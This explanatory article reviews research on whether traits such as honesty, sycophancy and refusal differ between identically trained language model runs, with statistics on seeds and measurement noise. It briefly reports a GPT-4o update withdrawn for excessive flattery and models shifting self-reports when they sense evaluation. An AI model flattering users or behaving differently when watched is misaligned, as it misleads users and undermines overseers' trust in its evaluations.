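# Do Character Traits Vary Across Pretraining Runs, and Do They Survive Making a Model Larger?

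## What is a character trait in a language model, and what differs between two training runs?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes an answer by choosing one token after another. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and what each layer does depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A mid-sized model has billions of weights, and training means finding good values for them.

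The first and longest stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of web pages, papers and code, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many developers add preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Throughout pretraining and post-training, the developer periodically saves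 a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, and can later test the model as it was at that point.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give unusually full figures for one such process. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days for their model with 32 billion weights, on up to 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), and post-training took about nine more. They estimated the cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. They also released the intermediate checkpoints, which most developers don't release.

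### Traits as patterns of behavior

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a character trait by a model's responses. This avoids the assumptions about an inner life that come with calling a chatbot honest or servile, which nobody knows how to check. They collect pairs of an input and the model's response, and define a measure as any function that turns a batch of these pairs into a score, such as the percentage of questions the model answered truthfully. The trait is that score. A program that answered at random would get a score too, so they also require the scores to be consistent. Over many batches, the scores *s*ᵢ should stay close to the trait *s*, so that the average of (*s*ᵢ − *s*)² is small. They call a list of such scores on several measures a character.

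One of their experiments illustrates this definition. They drew 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to gay and transgender people, recorded each model's share of hostile answers, and repeated the draw 100 times. GPT-4 gave the fewest hostile answers, and its scores varied little between draws. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had higher scores that varied more.

A single prompt is enough to show what honesty, sycophancy and refusal look like, though not to measure them:

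- Honesty: a user writes "Summarize the report I attached" and attaches nothing. An honest model points out that there is no report. A dishonest one makes up a summary.
- Sycophancy: a user writes "I'm quite sure 17 times 6 is 112. Is that right?" The answer is 102, and a sycophantic model agrees with the user anyway.
- Refusal: a user asks how to falsify a police report, a request that Ward and colleagues took from an existing data set. The model either explains or declines.

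Honesty is the hardest of these traits to score. Ward and colleagues measure truthfulness, meaning whether the answers are correct, but a model can be wrong without misrepresenting what it has learned.

A model's behavior also depends on what came before in the conversation. When Ward and colleagues placed earlier exchanges before their test questions, GPT-4 gave harmful answers at the same rate whatever those exchanges contained, but it tended to answer untruthfully after a long string of untruthful answers. A trait score therefore describes how a model behaves on a particular set of inputs, and comparing two models requires giving them the same inputs. The tests were multiple-choice, so it is unclear how far the scores apply to ordinary conversation.

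Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, set stricter tests, using records of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps with the help of tools). From 27,803 records covering 80 models they computed 318 features of action and wording. They kept a feature only if it was stable across examples of the same task, if differences between models carried over from one task to another, and if it told models apart. Seventy-nine features passed. For telling models apart they used the intraclass correlation:

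ICC = σ²(between models) / (σ²(between models) + σ²(within a model))

This is the share of the variation that lies between models rather than among one model's own records. Their threshold of 0.10 is low, since nine tenths of the variation can still come from within each model. They also found that the models' answers to a standard human personality questionnaire barely tracked what the models did, which is a good reason to define traits by behavior. Self-reported extraversion correlated at only 0.07 with how energetic the models' language was.

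Zhao and colleagues' analysis could be applied to training runs by replacing the models with runs of a single recipe. Their own data cannot show how much such runs differ, because a released model is normally one run of one recipe, and a difference between two released models therefore mixes the effect of the recipe with the effect of chance in each run. Separating the two requires several runs of the same recipe, and few developers train a large model twice.

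### Where chance enters

A recipe is everything the developer chooses: the data, the architecture and the settings. The rest of what shapes a training run is chance, and most of it comes from a seed, a number that starts the random-number generator and so fixes the random choices. In pretraining, the two that matter most are the starting values of the weights, which the program draws at random, and the order of the training text, which the program shuffles.

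Hardware is a less obvious source of differences between runs. Computers round the numbers they store, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). On a machine that keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1001. A GPU splits its sums among thousands of threads, and small delays in memory or scheduling change the order in which their results are added. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compared two runs with every other source of randomness held fixed. The runs came out identical on CPUs, but on GPUs their weights diverged within 100 training steps.

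Training amplifies even tiny numerical differences between runs, at least in small networks. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. Varying the starting weights, data order or hardware arithmetic produced nearly the same spread in results. Changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined.

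Their networks' accuracy hardly varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point around 90 percent, yet any two of the networks disagreed on more than 10 percent of the test images. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes the same pattern in models trained on different types of GPU, which can match in accuracy and still give very different predictions. If traits work the same way, two runs could produce models that refuse equally often but refuse different requests.

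Larger language models also vary between runs, sometimes in their overall scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) covers eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on standard benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, stayed fairly stable, so the apparent difference between two runs depends a good deal on the measure. These benchmarks test ability and provide little direct evidence about honesty or sycophancy.

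Developers can now remove the variation that hardware causes between runs. DeepSeek rewrote the low-level routines for its V4 models so that they always add numbers in the same order, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a minimal loss of speed. This makes a run repeatable but not necessarily typical, because another seed would still have produced a different model.

Post-training adds randomness of its own. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores from fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed spread roughly twice as widely as the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. Reinforcement learning probably adds more, since the model trains on its own randomly sampled answers. An answer that happens to earn a high reward early on changes what the model writes later, and therefore which answers are scored.

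Chance also affects the finished model's replies. The model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different replies. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it take the most probable token every time, but even then replies can vary. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarizes an explanation that the company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025: a server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes how it groups its sums, which changes the rounding. With the company's corrected routines, all 1,000 replies in a test were identical, but the model ran considerably slower. This kind of randomness doesn't change the weights, and a tester can average it out by asking more questions. But asking one model more questions won't show how a second training run would have turned out.

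### Does chance reach a model's personality?

Some people who train language models think that character can differ between training runs. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, users protested, in part because they found its replacement cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* reports how an OpenAI developer known as "Roon" explained why the company could not simply make another one. Roon says that a model's personality can shift with every training run, even on the same data, and names reinforcement learning as one of the random elements responsible.

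That is secondhand testimony. Roon gave no measurements, and OpenAI has published no comparison of repeated GPT-4o runs. The model's history does not settle the matter either. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, each with new post-training, and it withdrew the update of April 25, 2025 within days because the model had become too flattering. But OpenAI had changed the training recipe for that update, and the changes included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such changes can explain the flattery without random variation between runs.

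Another OpenAI developer has said nearly the opposite. After almost a year of training generative models, jbetker (2023) wrote in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* that large enough models, trained for long enough on the same data, all converge to the same point. The post's specific examples are image generators, while Roon was talking about a chatbot's personality after reinforcement learning, so both could be right. Neither remark is a substitute for repeating the training run several times and giving each resulting model the same trait test.

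### Three conditions

The question matters in practice because a developer could train several small models with the same recipe, test their traits, and enlarge the best-behaved one into the model people will use. This plan works only if three things are true.

A character trait varies across runs only if the runs differ in it by more than noise. If they don't, one run represents its recipe, and a developer who wants a more honest model has to change the recipe. That would be good for research, which mostly compares recipes using one run each. If the runs do differ, some of the effects that researchers credit to a recipe may be due to chance.

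The difference must also be measurable before training ends, or the plan takes much more compute. If a trait appears a tenth of the way through, training ten candidates to that point and finishing only the best one takes about as much compute as 1.9 full runs. If the trait appears only at the end, all ten runs must be finished. Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits, might reveal a trait earlier than conversation does. One result from Summers and Dinneen is discouraging. They kept their image classifiers identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and introduced randomness only afterwards, yet the finished networks varied in accuracy nearly as much as if they had differed from the start. At least in that small network, the early state did not determine where training ended up.

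Finally, the difference must survive both post-training and enlargement. The April 2025 update shows how far one round of post-training can move a trait, and a change that large could easily erase a slight advantage in the base model. Enlargement could also erase it. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to a model with 32 billion, which started from new random weights. Only the recipe carried over, so any differences the small models had gained by chance were lost. Keeping them would require model growth, which builds the larger model from the small one's trained weights.

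## How can a real difference between runs be told from noise?

Suppose a developer trains two models from one recipe and gives both the same 100 borderline requests. One model refuses 62 of them and the other 55. The gap may come from pretraining, post-training, the choice of requests, or random variation in the sampled replies. To find out, the developer has to repeat each step while keeping the earlier steps fixed, which statisticians call a nested design. The developer pretrains several base models from one recipe with different seeds, post-trains each base model several times with different seeds, then gives every resulting model the same prompts and samples several answers to each.

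In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a small language model that classifies text rather than writing it. They pretrained ten models at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 50 fine-tuned models per size for each task.

### Noise from answers, questions and judges

Noise from sampling answers, the lowest level of the design, is the easiest to calculate. If a model refuses a prompt with probability *p*, the standard error of the refusal rate measured from *n* answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, 20 answers give √(0.25/20) = 0.112, or about 11 percentage points. Two runs could therefore have measured refusal rates of 40 and 60 percent on this prompt without any real difference between them. Averaging over 1,000 such prompts reduces the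 standard error to about 0.35 points, so sampling noise is a serious problem mainly for single prompts.

The choice of prompts also adds noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) splits the variance of a score into a part from the randomness of the model's answers and a part from the choice of test questions. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the first part. Giving both models the same questions helps with the second, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when their scores are subtracted. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance threshold if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between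 2 and 4 points.

Measuring traits such as refusal usually also requires a judge, often another language model that labels each answer. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three judge models to score 141 answers to safety prompts. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

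A judge's strictness matters less when the aim is to compare runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, separates errors that shift all scores together from errors that change their order. If the developer uses the same judge throughout and it is equally strict with every run, its strictness doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change if the judge misinterprets the phrasing of one run, and the obvious way to check for this is to score the runs with a second judge.

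### Splitting the variance between training stages

Measuring the noise from training requires repeated runs. Here is an invented example with three base models trained with the same recipe, each post-trained twice. The figures are refusal rates, measured on enough prompts to make sampling noise negligible.

| Base model | First post-training seed | Second post-training seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
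| A | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| B | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| C | 65% | 67% | 66% |

Two models that share a base model differ by 2 points, which corresponds to a variance of 2. The averages for the three base models have a variance of 25. Post-training noise contributes 2/2 = 1 of that, because each average covers two models, and the pretraining run contributes the other 24. A single model's score therefore has a variance of 24 + 2 = 26, and pretraining accounts for 92 percent of it.

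Suppose the developer compares this recipe with a new one by training one model from each. As with released models, the gap between the two reflects both the change in recipe and chance. Even if the recipes were equally good, the gap would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 26), or 7.2 points, and adding prompts would not reduce it.

Repeating the training lowers the figure, but how much depends on which stage the developer repeats. Post-training the same two base models three times each lowers it only to 7.0 points, while pretraining three base models per recipe and post-training each once lowers it to 4.2. Averaging divides each source of variance by the number of times the design repeats that source, so the money should go to repeating the largest source.

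Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. The recipe explained 49 percent of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run explained 32 percent, and the post-training seed explained 19 percent.

A developer can also check for a pretraining effect by shuffling runs across pretraining seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a gender-bias score for several pretraining seeds of BERT, with five further training runs from each. The seed averages were 0.45 ± 0.11, while the averages for random groups of five runs, drawn without regard to pretraining seed, were 0.45 ± 0.05. If the pretraining seed had made no difference, the two spreads would have been about the same.

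### A study that measured its own noise

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found out late how much their fine-tuning runs varied. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they were teaching models to reason in Greek, and accuracy barely changed. They blamed the training data and built five more data sets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

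The usual margin of error for their 1,000-question test was ±3.4 points. They estimated that training noise is about twice as large, but this is rough because it compares the range of three scores (7.7 points) with a margin of error. Every effect they had measured from a single run was smaller than that range, so they withdrew five conclusions. One data set, which they had selected for well-structured reasoning, turned out to raise the score by only half a point more than a random selection of the same size.

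They also worked out how many runs a reliable comparison would take. To detect a true difference Δ with 90 percent probability, when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, each recipe needs about

*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

runs. With σ = 4.4 points, that means about 11 runs per recipe for their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. For pretraining, where each run costs far more, such numbers are out of reach for almost everyone.

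Even the standard deviation of 4.4 points is uncertain, because three runs are compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Two of the scores were nearly identical and the third was much lower. This looks more like an occasional failure than steady variation between runs, and a formula based on the standard deviation handles occasional failures badly. A 6.9-point difference in accuracy between two training procedures did hold up, based on 15 separately trained models.

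The models reasoned in Greek in all three runs, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. The noise in one measure therefore predicts the noise in another poorly, so honesty, sycophancy and refusal each need their own repeated runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos varied only the fine-tuning seed, so their figures don't include any variation from pretraining.

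### Averages and profiles

These comparisons use averages, which can hide disagreement on single items, as they did for Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers. Zhong and colleagues compared two mid-sized BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The models' accuracy differed by 0.1 points, but they disagreed on 8 percent of the test items. When the pretraining seed also differed, disagreement rose by about 2 points. A model's profile is the list of its refusal rates on every prompt.

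The natural way to compare two profiles is to correlate them across prompts, but noise lowers this correlation. With 20 answers per prompt, each refusal rate is off by up to about 11 points. The errors in the two profiles are unrelated, so even two copies of the same model would correlate at less than 1.

Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. It requires the reliability of each profile, meaning the share of the variance between prompts that is real and would reappear with fresh answers. To estimate it, the tester can split the 20 answers to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlate the resulting profiles. If they correlate at 0.905, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of all 20 answers together as 2 × 0.905/(1 + 0.905) = 0.95. The correction is then

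corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the observed correlation is 0.77 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.77/0.95 = 0.81. These numbers are close to those Chang and colleagues obtained for refusal. Two runs with identical profiles would have correlated at about 0.95 before correction and 1 after it, so most of the gap between 0.77 and 1 is a real difference. With only one answer per prompt, the reliability would have been 0.49, and the observed correlation between the same two runs would have been about 0.39.

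A corrected correlation of 0.81 between two runs does not show that pretraining caused the difference between them, because two post-trainings of the same base model might agree no better. The nested design tests this by post-training the same base model more than once. Correlation also ignores differences in average level. If one run refused every request exactly 10 percentage points more often than the other, the two would correlate perfectly, so a developer needs to compare average refusal rates as well as the pattern of refusals across requests.

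When reliability is low, the correction can produce impossible correlations. If both reliabilities are 0.2, for example, an observed correlation of 0.3 is corrected to 1.5. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared two measures of how difficult training images are for a classifier, each averaged over two seeds, and the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value for 70 of 100 image classes. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two profiles are independent. A judge that mislabels the same prompts for both runs violates this assumption and makes the runs look more alike than they are.

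### Why questionnaires are weak instruments

Comparing runs with a personality questionnaire would take much less work. The tester asks the model how far it agrees with a few dozen statements about itself and adds up the ratings. But the answers have known defects. *ActTraitBench* (2026) reviews evidence that models often agree with statements that contradict each other, and that even leading models can give different answers when retested. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes research showing that ratings shift toward what is socially desirable once a model can infer that someone is evaluating it. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) examines a related weakness, which is that many items have an obvious purpose. If post-training teaches every run the same flattering self-description, a questionnaire could miss real differences in how the runs behave.

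Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested directly whether self-descriptions predict behavior. They took 12 post-trained models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave them two questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" personality traits (such as agreeableness and extraversion) and one on self-regulation. Each model answered every item 27 times, under three standing instructions, three temperatures and three repeats. Under the same conditions the models did tasks adapted from psychology:

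- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- Bias: it matches names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: it answers factual questions, half of them altered to include made-up names, and states its confidence twice. The scores compare its confidence with its accuracy, and its first statement with its second.
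- Sycophancy: it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the score records whether it switches.

About 24 percent of the links between a self-reported trait and behavior on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the same direction as in humans, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. One model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, did clearly better than chance. When Han and colleagues also instructed models to play an agreeable character, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy did not measurably change.

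Chance alone would make only about 5 percent of links significant at the usual threshold, so the self-reports were probably related to behavior, but human psychology did not reliably predict the direction of the links. The analysis mainly looked at whether a model's self-reports and behavior change together when its settings change. Nobody seems to have tested whether, when training runs are compared, the run that describes itself as more honest is in fact more honest.

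A year later, several of the same researchers asked 11 models more specific questions about their intentions and attitudes toward the task they were about to do (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*). When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behavior fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 for honesty and 0.47 for sycophancy, while the Big Five still predicted almost nothing. In separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell to 0.53 and the one for sycophancy disappeared.

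The reason was that the sycophancy scores themselves changed when the questionnaire came earlier in the conversation. The models' scores with and without the questionnaire were uncorrelated (−0.02), compared with a correlation of 0.98 for implicit bias. A sycophancy test given in the same conversation as a questionnaire therefore partly measures the questionnaire's effect, and two runs could differ only in that effect.

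## How different are models trained by the same recipe?

The first evidence came from BERT, which developers usually downloaded pretrained and then fine-tuned for their own tasks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that repeated the training with new seeds. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that their fine-tuned models had similar test scores but generalized very differently. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) attributed the variation in scores about equally to the starting weights and the order of the data.

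D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) called the general problem underspecification. Many different models can fit the same training data and do equally well on the usual test, so the data and the score don't determine which one a run will produce. The differences appear on inputs unlike the training data. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) extended the comparison to pretraining, using 25 BERT models pretrained with different seeds. Most newer work uses models that write text.

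### Average scores

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each. The data and its order were the same every time, and only the seed for the starting weights changed. The finished models' scores, in percent, were very close:

| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds |
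|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 |

The spread is widest on the short tests. On HumanEval, 1.75 points is about three problems.

Results were similar in a comparison of models with 3 billion weights that varied both the starting weights and the data order. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained three such models on 21 billion tokens each. The models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten benchmarks. They scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3 on BLiMP, which tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Scores on parts of BLiMP varied much more.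 On words such as "any" and "ever", which are grammatical only in certain contexts, the models scored 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5.

Some of that variation between runs may be temporary, because BLiMP scores also changed a lot from one checkpoint to the next within a single run. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the experiment to test whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets helps a model learn. The warm-up clearly raised the benchmark average, by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in the three seeds. On BLiMP the change was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9, so a researcher with only one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain.

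A developer can find out which benchmarks are unreliable from a single training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with a billion weights, varying the starting weights in ten of them and the data order in the other ten. The benchmarks whose scores varied most across these runs were largely the ones whose scores fluctuated most between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order).

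The loss, the prediction error that training minimizes, also varies little between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) used a series of models to estimate the lowest loss its recipe could reach at any model size. The estimate was 3.43, and repeating it with three seeds changed it by at most 0.02.

The eight runs in *Physics of Language Models* are the main exception, because their benchmark accuracy varied widely. Their perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) was still fairly stable across runs. These models were smaller than the ones Madaan and colleagues trained and were trained on half as much text, but it is unclear whether that explains the difference.

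### Fifty runs and two failures

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a public collection of fifty training runs for smaller models. It builds on Pythia, an open family of models with one run per size, by adding nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of English documents with 300 billion tokens, and saved 154 checkpoints. Each run's random seed set both the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

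Training went much the same way in nearly all the runs. Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy, and at every size the scores began to rise around step 1,000, though scores on gender-bias tests were less steady. Similar accuracy on the harder benchmarks is weaker evidence that the runs are alike, because every model was guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information such as parts of speech, sentiment and topic from the models' internal activations. The probes' results developed similarly across seeds, and their curves for different model sizes correlated at 0.94 or more.

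Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model were the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error.

To see what had gone wrong, van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance. They fitted a model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. A normal run passed through the states in order, from 0 to 4. The two failed runs entered state 2 too early, never reached state 3, jumped to state 4, and then fell back to state 0 as their performance collapsed.

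The weights of the failed runs looked unusual long before their scores dropped, but the method predicted final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so a developer could not rely on it to stop such a run early. Its success at 410 million weights also depended on the two failed runs. At 160 million weights, where every run was normal, the states explained 3 percent of the variation in accuracy, so they are useful for detecting a broken run but explain little about how healthy runs differ.

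### Abilities that only some runs learn

Average scores can hide an ability that one run has and another lacks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At the smallest size, every model failed. At larger sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and the successful group grew with size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump in ability, even though the share of successful runs rose gradually.

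Pretraining a large model many times was too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers took finished Qwen2.5 models and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They did this 80 times per setting and trained each copy further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mixture, the copies with half a billion weights split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. All 80 copies with 1.5 billion weights learned the format. The split did not appear in the training loss, which formed a single smooth cluster across seeds.

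In another experiment, they trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder rule based on word order. Most of the models with six layers learned the correct rule and scored 100 percent on sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some learned the cruder rule and scored zero. Models with three layers had not learned either rule consistently and clustered around 70 percent. The runs differed more at the larger size because each model followed its own rule consistently. This is a very pure case of underspecification, and it seems a closer analogy to a character trait than a failure to add numbers does.

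These are toy models or partly retrained ones, but full pretraining runs also differ in when they learn a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the PolyPythias checkpoints by giving each model a sequence that starts to repeat and checking whether its most probable next token continued the repetition. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training.

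The ability appeared abruptly in each run, together with changes in the attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance.

Larger models learned such abilities earlier on average, so some of the differences between small runs are probably differences in timing. A run that lacks an ability at the end might have acquired it with more training. But the tasks were elementary, and a larger model has harder abilities to learn, which it may learn just as irregularly. The ten 7B runs were too short to show this, since they still scored at chance on MMLU in its standard format after 210 billion tokens. When Madaan and colleagues trained a single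 13B model for longer, its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens.

### How runs move apart

Training computes each correction from the current weights, so two runs with slightly different weights receive slightly different corrections, and the gap can grow. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues measured how small the initial difference can be and still grow. They trained a small image classifier to a chosen point, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and trained both to the end with the same images in the same order and no other randomness.

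To tell whether the two finished networks had reached different solutions, they blended their weights. If θ and θ′ are the weights of the two networks, *L* is the loss and α is the share of the first network in the blend, the barrier between them is the largest value of

*L*(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − α*L*(θ) − (1 − α)*L*(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. A barrier near zero means that every blend works about as well as the originals. A high barrier means that the blends are worse, so the networks solve the task in incompatible ways. When Kwok and colleagues made the change at the very start, altering a single weight was enough to produce a high barrier. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not lower it, so the two were probably not the same network in a different arrangement.

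This sensitivity fades quickly. The same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5 percent of the way through training. Halfway through training, only a change a tenth as large as the initial random weights still produced a barrier. Widening the network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable but did not remove the early sensitivity.

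Summers and Dinneen's classifiers still varied when randomness began a tenth of the way through training. The apparent conflict with Kwok and colleagues' result may arise because Kwok and colleagues made one change and then kept everything else identical, while Summers and Dinneen let in new randomness at every later step. A solution that is stable in the sense of having no barrier between two networks also doesn't guarantee stable behavior, because the networks can still give different answers to individual examples.

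Kwok and colleagues tested language models only in fine-tuning, where early changes again mattered more than late ones. For pretraining, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how far apart the PolyPythias runs were at each stage. They used the KL divergence. For a given passage, let *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) be the probabilities that two runs assign to the next token *s*. Then

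KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two runs make identical predictions and grows as they differ. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and 4,662 positions in held-out text, and found four phases:

- Up to about step 16, the runs hardly change. All of them still give every token roughly the same probability.
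- From step 16 to 256, they become much more alike. They learn how common each token is and predict common tokens regardless of context.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they move apart sharply as they start to use the context, each in its own way.
- After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. The larger models do so faster, while the smallest hardly do so at all and end about as far apart as they began.

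The runs' predictions improved throughout, even while they were diverging from each other. For example, suppose a certain word follows a passage half the time. Early in training, two runs both give it a probability of 10 percent, so the divergence between them is zero. Later, one run gives it 30 percent and the other 70 percent. Both are now closer to the true 50 percent, but the divergence between them has risen to 0.34.

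The sharp separation ends within the first 1.4 percent of training, at the same time as induction heads appear. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilize training, but the only evidence is this timing. The learning rate is also changing during this period, which may affect the pattern.

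The late return toward agreement is encouraging for larger models, although 410 million weights is still small. The five seeds analyzed included seed 3, one of the two failed runs at that size, so healthy runs probably agree somewhat better than these figures show. BERT models showed the same late pattern of separation and slow return. Runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they had started.

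### Agreement on individual answers

The PolyPythias runs agreed much less on single questions than on average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of each run with those of seed 0 at the same size, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models were then choosing the same wrong answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each question has four options and the models use them equally often, chance agreement is 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. These models were weak, and agreement on tests of ability should rise as models improve, because two runs that each answer 90 percent of the questions correctly must agree on at least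 80 percent of them.

Two runs can get nearly equal scores and still disagree on many questions. Suppose they answer 10,000 questions, and on 1,000 of them one run is right and the other wrong. If it is random which run is right each time, most of these differences cancel, and the scores typically differ by about 0.3 points. On a test with 100 questions and ten such disagreements, they typically differ by about 3 points. These gaps correspond to standard deviations between seeds of 0.22 and 2.2 points. Madaan and colleagues measured 0.12 on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, and 2.04 on COPA, which has about 100. The small spread in their scores therefore doesn't show that the ten models gave the same answers.

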